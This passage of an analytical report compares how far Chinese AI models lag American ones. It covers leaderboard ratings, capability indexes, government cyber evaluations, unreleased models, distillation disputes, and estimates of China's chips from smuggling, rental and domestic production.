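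That forecast may have been too slow. In scaling01's figures, Mythos Preview is almost level with Claude Fable 5, a public model from June. By early November, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the index used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). The two indexes combine different tests, so this does not refute the forecast, but it shows how quickly one release can move ahead of a trend.

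### A lead of 2.7 percent

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 put the American lead at 2.7 percent. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people send a question to two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Arena uses the votes to rate the models, much as chess federations use game results to rate players. In March 2026 the best American model was rated 1,503 and the best Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 39 points.

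Only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If one model's rating is *D* points higher than another's, the probability that a voter prefers its answer is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

For a difference of 39 points, 10^(−39/400) is about 0.80, so the probability that the American model wins a comparison is 1/1.80, or about 55.6 percent.

The 2.7 percent is the 39-point lead divided by a rating of 1,464. It doesn't measure how much more capable the American model is, because the scale's zero is arbitrary. For the same reason, a day at 20°C is not twice as hot as a day at 10°C. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave every win rate unchanged but reduce the lead to 1.6 percent, and subtracting 1,000 would raise it to 8.4 percent.

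The win rate of 55.6 percent is a sounder figure, but it measures how well the models please voters. Voters can judge whether an answer is clear and well laid out more easily than they can spot a subtle error in a long program, and both models may answer everyday questions well. Rankings also vary with the kind of question. When Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July, it beat the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website). Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in Arena's broader ranking for text. A week later, as described below, British and American government testers found the same model far behind at cyberattacks.

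Percentages from other scales are no more reliable. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, used three data sources covering 447 models and found an American lead of between 1.4 and 6.8 percent in March, depending on the metric. The highest figure is nearly five times the lowest, though both compare the same countries at the same time. SPAR concludes that the evidence does not support confident claims about the gap in either direction. The evidence does support some claims about the lag, which is measured in units of time that mean the same on every scale.

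### Matching models by date

Epoch AI publishes a long-running estimate of the lag. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many tests, known as benchmarks, into one score for each AI model. Epoch fits a statistical model to all the known results to estimate each AI model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty and slope. The slope is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with ability. This method can place two AI models on the same scale even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

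Epoch AI measures the lag on a given day by taking the best Chinese model's score so far and finding the last date when the leading American model scored no higher. Scores within one point of each other count as equal. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The longest lag came in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The data end around December 2025, so the average describes an earlier period than most of the estimates below.

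The method is only as precise as the scores. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, one of the best Chinese models of 2025, scored 145.3. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so Epoch counted it as still ahead. But the confidence interval for Qwen3-Max ran from 139.8 to 153.2, so the model's true ability could have been well below o3's or close to that of the best American models in December.

Raschka uses the testing firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which is meant for comparing models over time. For each major open-weight model, Raschka starts from the day the weights became public and looks back to the first day a publicly available closed model had matched or exceeded its score. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points, 31 more than Kimi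 K3.1 Pro.

Because companies release models every few weeks or months, scores rise in jumps and rarely match exactly. If the leader scores 300 points in January and 340 in May, and the follower scores 320 in July, the follower is two months behind the model above it and six months behind the model below. When no score matches exactly, Raschka compares each model with the one above, which gives the shorter lag. scaling01 reports both lags for Kimi K3, which came out 4.4 months after the American model just above it and 5.3 months after the one just below. Both figures use a preliminary score on Epoch's scale that scaling01 calculated from the first test results.

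Another option is to fit a smooth line to each country's best models and measure the time between the lines. For Kimi K3, this gives a gap of about 6.1 months. A trend line depends less on when models happen to be released, but it responds slowly to a real change of pace, so it could understate a sudden Chinese advance.

### Hard tests and easy ones

In April 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, known as CAISI, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had examined up to then. CAISI (2026) found that it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released about eight months earlier. The tests covered five fields. The table compares DeepSeek's results with those of GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison:

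| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71% | 32% | 39 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software engineering) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| FrontierScience (expert-level science) | 79% | 74% | 5 |
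| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 99% | 96% | 3 |
| PUMaC 2024 (mathematics) | 96% | 96% | 0 |

Anyone who used only the mathematics tests would conclude that China had caught up. On the first three tests the American model solves far more of the tasks. (CAISI estimated DeepSeek's hacking score from a sample of the challenges.)

The contrast is partly a matter of arithmetic. CAISI's method resembles Epoch's, but it gives each task only a difficulty and no slope. The probability that a model solves a task depends on the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. On the resulting scale, 400 points multiply the odds of success by about ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points multiplies the odds by about 14, whatever the task, but its effect on the success rate depends on how hard the task is:

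| DeepSeek's success rate on a task | Rate for a model with 14 times the odds |
|---|---|
| 5% | about 43% |
| 50% | about 93% |
| 95% | about 99.6% |

The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on a task of medium difficulty and fewer than five on an easy one. Once the trailing model gets nearly everything right, the test can barely show the leading model's advantage. Every benchmark reaches this stage as models improve, so evaluators have to keep replacing their tests. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, deals with this by dividing the history of open-weight models into eras and comparing the models in each era on the benchmarks that mattered at the time.

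The measured gap also depends on whether developers can see the questions. PortBench is private, and only a limited number of outsiders may have seen the ARC-AGI-2 tasks that CAISI used. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found open-weight models roughly eight to ten months behind the closed frontier on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare a model for a public test, sometimes unintentionally, because the questions appear on web pages they use as training data. Private tests may also be harder, so preparation may not explain the whole difference.

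CAISI has an interest in finding a long lag, which would suit a government that wants to show that its companies are ahead and its export controls are working. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and CAISI describes itself as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". It reduced the room for bias by choosing its benchmarks before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. The private-test figure from the analysis of 17 benchmarks is also close to CAISI's eight months, so the government's interest probably doesn't explain much of the result. DeepSeek, which has the opposite interest, published a selection of tests that put V4 Pro only about two months behind.

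CAISI's figure was also soon out of date. CAISI later judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, to be similar overall to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months.

### Cyberattacks

Governments have measured cyber capability more closely than most other capabilities because a model that can break into computer networks is an immediate danger. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first public analysis of the gap between open-weight and closed models in cyber capability. The institute estimated that open-weight models lag by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

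The range reflects two kinds of test. One is a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well on these as American models released four months earlier. The other is a 32-step simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. A longer lag on longer tasks would matter, since a real attack requires an AI agent to plan and recover from mistakes over many hours. But AISI treats the network comparison as the weaker evidence because AISI has only a few simulated networks. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long task.

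*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in both tests. On average, it reached step 17 of the network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Kimi K3 completed the entire attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models succeeded in six and seven. On ExploitBench, which consists of 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. The top American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Kimi K3 never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

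By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capability at six to seven months, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. The American frontier had moved a long way in the meantime. AISI had warned that its own figures did not predict whether open-weight models would reproduce the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Epoch's estimate dates from 16 October, so it does not include Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot launched a week later and which was the strongest open-weight model overall by December.

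### The same models on different scales

Several evaluators have measured the same Chinese models, so their methods can be compared on the same model. A series by yaroslavvb in *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis's main ranking. On that index, DeepSeek V4 Pro was 2.2 months behind, a quarter of CAISI's figure. The table gives the lag in months. Both figures for Kimi K3 are scaling01's, and the one in the last column is based on the model's estimated score on Epoch's index. The other figures in that column are CAISI's.

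| Model | Intelligence Index | AISI, short hacking tasks | AISI, long network attack | Broad set of tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 | 5 | more than 7 | about 8 |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.4 | 4 | just under 7 | about 6 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 | – | – | 4.4 to 5.3 |

The Intelligence Index shows the shortest lag for all three models. According to scaling01, 58 percent of its weight goes to agentic tasks and short coding problems. Developers everywhere work hard to improve these skills, and scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general ability. On research mathematics problems, which offer less commercial reward, early results put Kimi K3 behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

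The shorter figures are therefore most relevant to a government worried about its companies losing customers to cheap Chinese models, while the longer ones are more useful to one concerned about cyberattacks or about AI systems that do scientific research. Averaging the figures would not help for either purpose.

### Which models, on which day, under what conditions

Several of these estimates compare open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same as comparing China with the United States. The two comparisons were nearly equivalent for most of 2026, but since Alibaba withheld the weights of Qwen4-Max, a measure limited to open-weight models can overstate China's lag. It can also hide China's lead among open-weight models. By Raschka's count, the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed frontier on 3 December, about three months further back than China's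 Kimi K3.1 Pro.

The measured lag also depends on the day chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model comes out, and none did in those 29 days. Willison (2026) recorded in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October. Counting from that date gives a lag at release of 52 days. The earlier date is better for judging national capability, since China had the model whether or not foreigners could download it.

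Capability gaps can change even more abruptly. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, welcomed Kimi K3.1 Pro as proof that China was back after two quiet months, and reported Artificial Analysis's assessment that its weights would cut the gap between open and closed models from 12 points to 3. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) put the model 11 to 12 points behind the top closed models on the Intelligence Index. American companies had released stronger models in between, but the lag in time had grown only to three months.

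A change in the index itself can have a similar effect. In April, Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 a score of 60 on the Intelligence Index and the best open-weight models 54. In October, the much newer Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58. American models had not become weaker, but Raschka notes that the tests in the index change between versions, and harder tests would lower every score. Subtracting April's gap from October's would therefore be meaningless, which is why Raschka used the separate Progress Index.

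Test conditions can favour either side. For the assessment of Kimi K3, the government testers turned off the safeguards that normally stop American models from helping with attacks. This is the right choice for estimating what the American developers have achieved, but the public cannot use those models in that state. AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open-weight models, because it did not search for the instructions and settings that would make them perform best.

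AISI also gave each model the same allowance of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. An equal budget in dollars would have produced a different comparison. At the developers' advertised prices, one full run at the simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. An attacker with $85 could therefore run DeepSeek about 70 times. Repeated attempts help a great deal with a step that the model completes occasionally, though not with one that it can never do.

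### What holds whichever method one uses

Every overall index and government evaluation ranks the best public American model above the best public Chinese one, though Chinese models have won particular categories, such as front-end coding in July. The American lead was small on Arena and large in CAISI's tests. Mozilla, which promotes open-source software and so has reason to hope for a different result, also put Chinese open-weight models about four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

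Every estimate of the lag for a leading Chinese model released in 2026 is under a year, and the 14-month lag of May 2024 has not recurred. When evaluators have compared kinds of test directly, the lag has usually been longer on private or lengthy tests. These conclusions apply only to models that outsiders can test, since, as Raschka points out, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

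Whether China is catching up is much less certain. AISI found a shorter lag in cyber capability in mid-2026 than in 2025. Epoch's estimate of the lag for open-weight models rose slightly, from an average of three months (about 7 points) in October 2025 to four months (8 points) for early 2026. scaling01's trend lines, which included Kimi K3 on both indexes, showed China overtaking the United States in late 2027 on the Intelligence Index but never on Epoch's index. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, judged that Kimi K3 had cut the lag to perhaps three to five months, from a debated six to nine.

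A single release can move the lag by more than any of these trends. DeepSeek V3 was 9.8 months behind when it came out in December 2024, by yaroslavvb's estimate. DeepSeek-R1 came out the next month and was 130 days behind, a little over four months, by Raschka's estimate. In mid-2026 the company Doubleword extrapolated the recent lags on one index and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December 2026, though it warned that a single benchmark did not give the whole picture. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on the same day.

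Even the longest of the 2026 estimates is shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei wants. Strictly speaking, a safe pause would depend on how long Chinese companies would take to catch up, which could be longer than the lag if they are short of chips. But a government that wanted to rely on that extra time would need evidence about China's chips and research, which test scores cannot provide.

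## What public evidence leaves out

Test scores describe the models that developers have chosen to sell or publish. A government assessing a rival would also want to know about unreleased models, any help the developer got from other companies' systems, the chips available for the next training run, and any military work. Some of these omissions make China look weaker than it is and others make it look stronger, so an analyst cannot correct for them by adding a few months to the estimated gap between the two countries or subtracting a few from it.

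### Models that stay inside the company

In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government and consulted it on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods and the "exact discovery timelines".

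The only public date for this ability is "in recent months", so an analyst cannot calculate a lag for it. Outsiders also cannot easily judge how serious the discovery is. According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), saw no immediate and widespread threat on 2 December, but the NSA, in its own notice that day, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information.

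The companies had been much more open in July. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Claude Mythos Preview had helped researchers attack HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The December findings concern cryptography that people rely on, and the companies published almost nothing about how they reached them. There are good reasons to withhold those details, but doing so means public evidence is likely to be thinnest for the abilities that matter most to a rival.

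Unreleased models bias the comparison towards whichever country holds back less. Suppose that the public lag is *L* months, that American developers have a capability *a* months before they release it, and that Chinese developers have it *c* months before. The lag between the two countries' internal models is then

*L* + *a* − *c*.

If China's public models are three months behind America's, and American companies hold models back for four months while Chinese companies do so for one, the true lag is six months. If the holding times are reversed, the two countries are level. These holding times are invented, because nobody outside the companies knows the real ones.

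### What OpenAI disclosed about its own progress

OpenAI has given one partial view of its unreleased work in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which reports the pretraining loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. It is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction.

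杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 "困惑度" 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, lists losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. At about 0.76, models began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years. If the losses use natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability assigned to the right token rose from about 37 percent for GPT-3.5 to about 47 percent for the models at 0.76. That increase looks small compared with the change in what the models can do, and Pachocki does not claim to know which new abilities the next reduction in loss will bring.

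In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Three months of progress at the new rate would have taken about 21 months at the old rate. A company that keeps a model to itself for three months may therefore be hiding a much larger advance than it would have hidden in 2024.

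Tests of public models probably understate the American frontier. OpenAI's data include an internal model that Cotra and Denain left out of their fit, and *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points to a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2. The tests understate the frontier by at least the size of that gap.

It is less clear whether the fast rate will last. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, with plenty of spare chips. If so, the rate should drop once OpenAI has caught up to what it could already have achieved. OpenAI also admits that the sample of code is small.

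Loss also leaves out about half of what makes a model capable. GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar losses, but GPT-5.2 is far stronger because OpenAI improved it mostly in post-training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve on 4 December, but companies divide text into tokens differently and test on different samples, so the two curves cannot show which company is ahead.

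Both disclosures came from American companies. Pachocki acknowledges that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", and some of those competitors are Chinese. For now, such openness helps Beijing estimate how far the United States has advanced more than it helps Washington estimate China's progress.

### What outsiders know about Chinese internal models

Very little information of this kind is public about Chinese developers, and some of it comes from leaks. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* sets out to test statements in one leaked transcript, including those about what DeepSeek could do with its reported compute and how Huawei's machines compare with Nvidia's. It also examines Meituan's claim to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Analysts can learn from such a leak what someone in the industry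 said, but they still have to work out whether it was accurate.

For most of 2026, it was reasonable to argue that Chinese companies held little back. They were behind, wanted users and prestige, and published strong models soon after finishing them. American companies had more chips for internal work and more reason to test a dangerous model at length before selling it. If that is right, *a* is larger than *c* and the public lag understates the American lead. But this is an inference from incentives, and the incentives are changing.

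Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max is a limited sign of the change. Outsiders can still test the model's abilities, but they cannot remove its safeguards or retrain it. They may also be unable to find out the parameter count, which they need for a common estimate of training compute. That estimate multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token by the number of training tokens, and then by six.

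A larger change would come if a Chinese company finished a model and did not sell it at all, because public tests would then understate China's capabilities. A model that could break widely used cryptography would be an obvious one to withhold. Anthropic and OpenAI observe in their statement that "American labs are not the only research labs". A Chinese company with such a result would have the same reasons to keep quiet as they had, and its government would probably insist on it.

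### Scores that developers report themselves

In the first days after a release, most available scores come from the developer. SPAR compared data sources and found that developers' own scores run about five points higher than those of independent testers, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. A developer can raise its score without cheating, for example by choosing the instructions and settings that best suit its model.

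If both countries' scores come from developers, the exaggeration largely cancels out of the gap, though both models look better than they are. But if an analyst compares a new model's self-reported score with an older model's independent one, the new model looks about five points too strong, whichever country it comes from. Five points would cancel most of the American advantage that CAISI measured on its science tests. Announcements that China has caught up often appear in the first days after a model's release, so this error probably favours China more often in headlines than in careful indexes.

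SPAR's data showed no clear difference in how much the two countries exaggerate, but this does not prove that they exaggerate equally. The finding also does not cover the choice of tests. DeepSeek's choice put V4 Pro about six months closer to the frontier than CAISI's did, a much larger effect than five points on any one test.

### Copied ability

American companies say that part of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of their models. In January 2025 OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had used its models' outputs for distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If an average exchange ran to 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion tokens, which is very small compared with the trillions that developers use in pre-training but a useful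 amount for post-training.

DeepSeek has denied the main charge. In connection with their 2025 article in *Nature*, its researchers wrote that they had not trained the R1 model on reasoning examples copied from OpenAI. They added that the web pages in their training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models, and that a model could learn from these indirectly. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute because Anthropic holds the records of the accounts, the Chinese companies hold their training data, and each side has a commercial reason for its version.

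Distillation does not make a test score wrong. A model that learned to break into networks by imitating Claude can still break into networks, and a government worried about attacks this month does not need to know where the skill came from. The score is misleading only as a guide to future progress. If American companies stopped developing better models, Chinese developers could keep copying until they matched the best model they could query, but they would need their own research and chips to go further.

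China may therefore be less able to advance alone than the lag in the tests suggests. The lag would also be a poor guide to what would happen during an American pause, when Chinese companies might catch up quickly and then slow down. How much they would slow depends on how much of their progress is copied, which the evidence does not establish. Imitation of American chatbots does not easily explain why Kimi K3 beat the best American models at front-end coding in July. American developers can also learn from the weights and methods that Chinese companies publish, so some of the borrowing may go the other way.

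Rivals cannot distil a model they cannot query, so American companies make their work harder to copy when they keep more models internal. This also leaves outsiders less able to measure how far those companies have advanced.

### From chips to capability

Chips are harder to hide than model files, and analysts use them as indirect evidence of what a country could train. They first convert different chips into a common unit, the H100-equivalent. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, a chip's value in this unit is its peak operations per second divided by those of an Nvidia H100. Analysts then estimate how many H100-equivalents a developer could devote to one training run, for how long and with how much idle time, which gives the total number of operations in the run, measured in FLOP. Finally, they allow for improvements in algorithms and compare the result with models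 whose compute and abilities they know.

Peak speed overstates how useful some chips are for training, which also depends on how fast a chip can fetch data from memory and exchange it with other chips. Chinese chips tend to be weaker in these respects. Huawei's 950PR falls somewhere between the H100 and the H200 overall, but it trails the H200 in computing speed and memory bandwidth, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects 12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. A count in H100-equivalents can therefore make China's domestic chips look more useful for frontier training than they are.

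For China's total, ChinaTalk published two estimates by different methods. One analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, smuggling reports and the likely use of Western cloud services, and reached about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI industry needs for its workloads and reached about 2.8 million. The second analyst describes parts of the method as guesswork and admits that both could be wrong "in ways that happen to equalize". The components of the total are much less certain than that agreement suggests:

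| Source of compute | Estimate in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal purchases and domestic production, through 2025 | about 1.2 million |
| Smuggled chips, through 2025 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| H200s sold under American licences since December 2025 | about 40,000 |
| Capacity rented from foreign cloud companies | 670,000 to 9 million |

The smuggling range is a 90 percent confidence interval from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Its median is 660,000, about a third of all China's compute at the time. Indictments and press investigations document nearly 300,000 of these. The 1.2 million in the first row follows from Epoch's estimate that this documented amount equals roughly a quarter of what China had obtained legally or made itself.

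An analyst who counted only licensed imports and Chinese chips would underestimate China's AI compute by a wide margin. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, thinks that smuggled and remotely accessed chips make up almost half of it. Nvidia told investors in its annual filing that it was "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, and Grunewald estimates that only about 40,000 H200s have entered mainland China since Washington began to allow their sale. (An H200 has about the same peak speed as an H100, so each counts as one H100.) Domestic production has not filled the gap so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks enough high-bandwidth memory.

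### Smuggled chips

Customs records are one way to look for smuggled chips. According to Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. *No Red Flags*, an analysis for SemiAnalysis by Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), finds a bigger mismatch in trade with Taiwan, for which China reports 75 times the value that Taiwan does.

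A mismatch between Chinese and Taiwanese trade figures does not by itself show smuggling. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so a Taiwanese server that passes through Malaysia appears in China's figures as an import from Taiwan but in Taiwan's as an export to Malaysia. The same customs category also includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. Prices are better evidence. Nanos and colleagues calculate that servers going through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 each on average, far too much for ordinary servers. They conclude that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), which uses Chinese government records as well as trade and company data, also traces restricted chips to Chinese universities.

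Even a single company's chips can be hard to count. Megaspeed, a Singapore firm with close ties to China, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Grunewald reports that when Nvidia audited the firm, it found about 86,000 but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling.

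On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). He had never before acknowledged smuggling to China (NPR, *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026). The admission carries some weight because it went against Nvidia's interest in selling more chips abroad. But Huang gave no number, denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold to smugglers, and said the company had no proof against Megaspeed, which the Justice Department is also investigating (AP, *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, 2026). The testimony strengthens the case that smuggling happens but does not narrow Epoch's range.

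### Rented chips

A Chinese developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre and train a model on them over the internet. Until November this was generally legal if neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed bought servers for South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba, among others. At the December hearing the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips this way in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

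Little about the scale of this renting is public. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* starts from the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents that large American cloud providers own, subtracts what American laboratories rent, and bounds China's use between 670,000 and 9 million. The upper bound is the most that could be available, and actual use is probably much lower. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, gives the equivalent of 1 million H100s for 2026 and a forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

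American policy has changed since that forecast came out in October. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security issued an interim rule as part of the Commerce Department's effort to restrict Chinese use of data centres abroad. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries, and that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. They also note that Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from China. If the new rule works, the October estimates will overstate the compute China can rent in 2027. The rule could also push some buyers from renting compute, which leaves contracts and bills, to smuggling chips, which buyers try to conceal.

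Rented chips also distort the comparison. An estimate that assigns chips to their owner's country counts a server in an American company's data centre as American even while Alibaba trains a model on it, which makes the American advantage look larger than it is.

### How the uncertainties multiply

This affects estimates of capability. For chips inside China alone at the end of 2025, the figures above give a low total of about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (1.2 million plus 290,000) and a high total of about 2.8 million (1.2 million plus 1.6 million).

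Better algorithms and data make each chip worth more. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed for a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly by ten times or more, and that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by close to an order of magnitude. Suppose that the true rate for Chinese developers is somewhere between three and ten times a year. After one year, the same chips can do the work of this many at the start:

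| | Chips | Gain in efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 1.5 million | 3 times | 4.5 million |
| High estimate | 2.8 million | 10 times | 28 million |

The chip totals differ by a factor of 1.9 and the efficiency gains by a factor of 3.3, so the results differ by a factor of a little over 6. Both errors are unlikely to be at their extremes together, and if they are independent, the likely range is closer to a factor of 4. Adding the bounds for rented capacity raises the full range to a factor of about 18.

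These factors can be converted into months of progress. If training compute at the frontier grows fourfold a year, as the UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimate implies, and efficiency grows by between three and ten times, effective compute grows by between 12 and 40 times a year. A factor of 6 then corresponds to six to nine months of progress. The published estimates of the lag from tests span only about six and a half months.

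The calculation also assumes that analysts know how China uses its chips. A country with 2 million of them could use a twentieth or a fifth for its largest training run, and that choice alone would change the result by another factor of 4. Most of China's chips are spread among many companies and run existing models for customers, so the total is a better guide to what China could do in an emergency than to what any laboratory is doing now. Chip counts are therefore more useful for ruling out extreme claims than for determining how far China has advanced.

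Satellite images help with the same task. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, combined them with Huawei's documents to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They estimate that it has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI computers and about 7 percent of the compute of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Satellite images cannot show which model the computers are training, but they make it hard to believe that China already has an unnoticed site to match Colossus 2.

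### Military and classified work

Armed forces publish few test scores, so public comparisons leave out military AI in both countries. Secretly training a frontier model from scratch would take a very large number of chips and a great deal of electricity, and would probably leave some trace in the evidence described above. Adapting an existing model for military use takes far less of both. An army could retrain an open-weight model on classified data in an ordinary data centre, and neither customs records nor satellite images would show it. The resulting system might be much better than the public model, but only at one task, such as finding targets in images.

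The size of this bias and the country it favours are unknown. Senators worry about Chinese forces using American chips, while Huang told them that Nvidia had considered the Chinese military unlikely to depend on American technology. Neither side offers public evidence about what the Chinese military has built.

Intelligence agencies have said more about China's aims than about its models. The US intelligence community's *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025 judged that China almost certainly has a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. This judgement of intent cannot be used to estimate how many months China is behind. NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn* reports that in June 2026 the Five Eyes partners (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned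 about AI-assisted attacks: "The timeline is not years, it is months". The warning concerned frontier AI in general and gave no estimate of China's capabilities.

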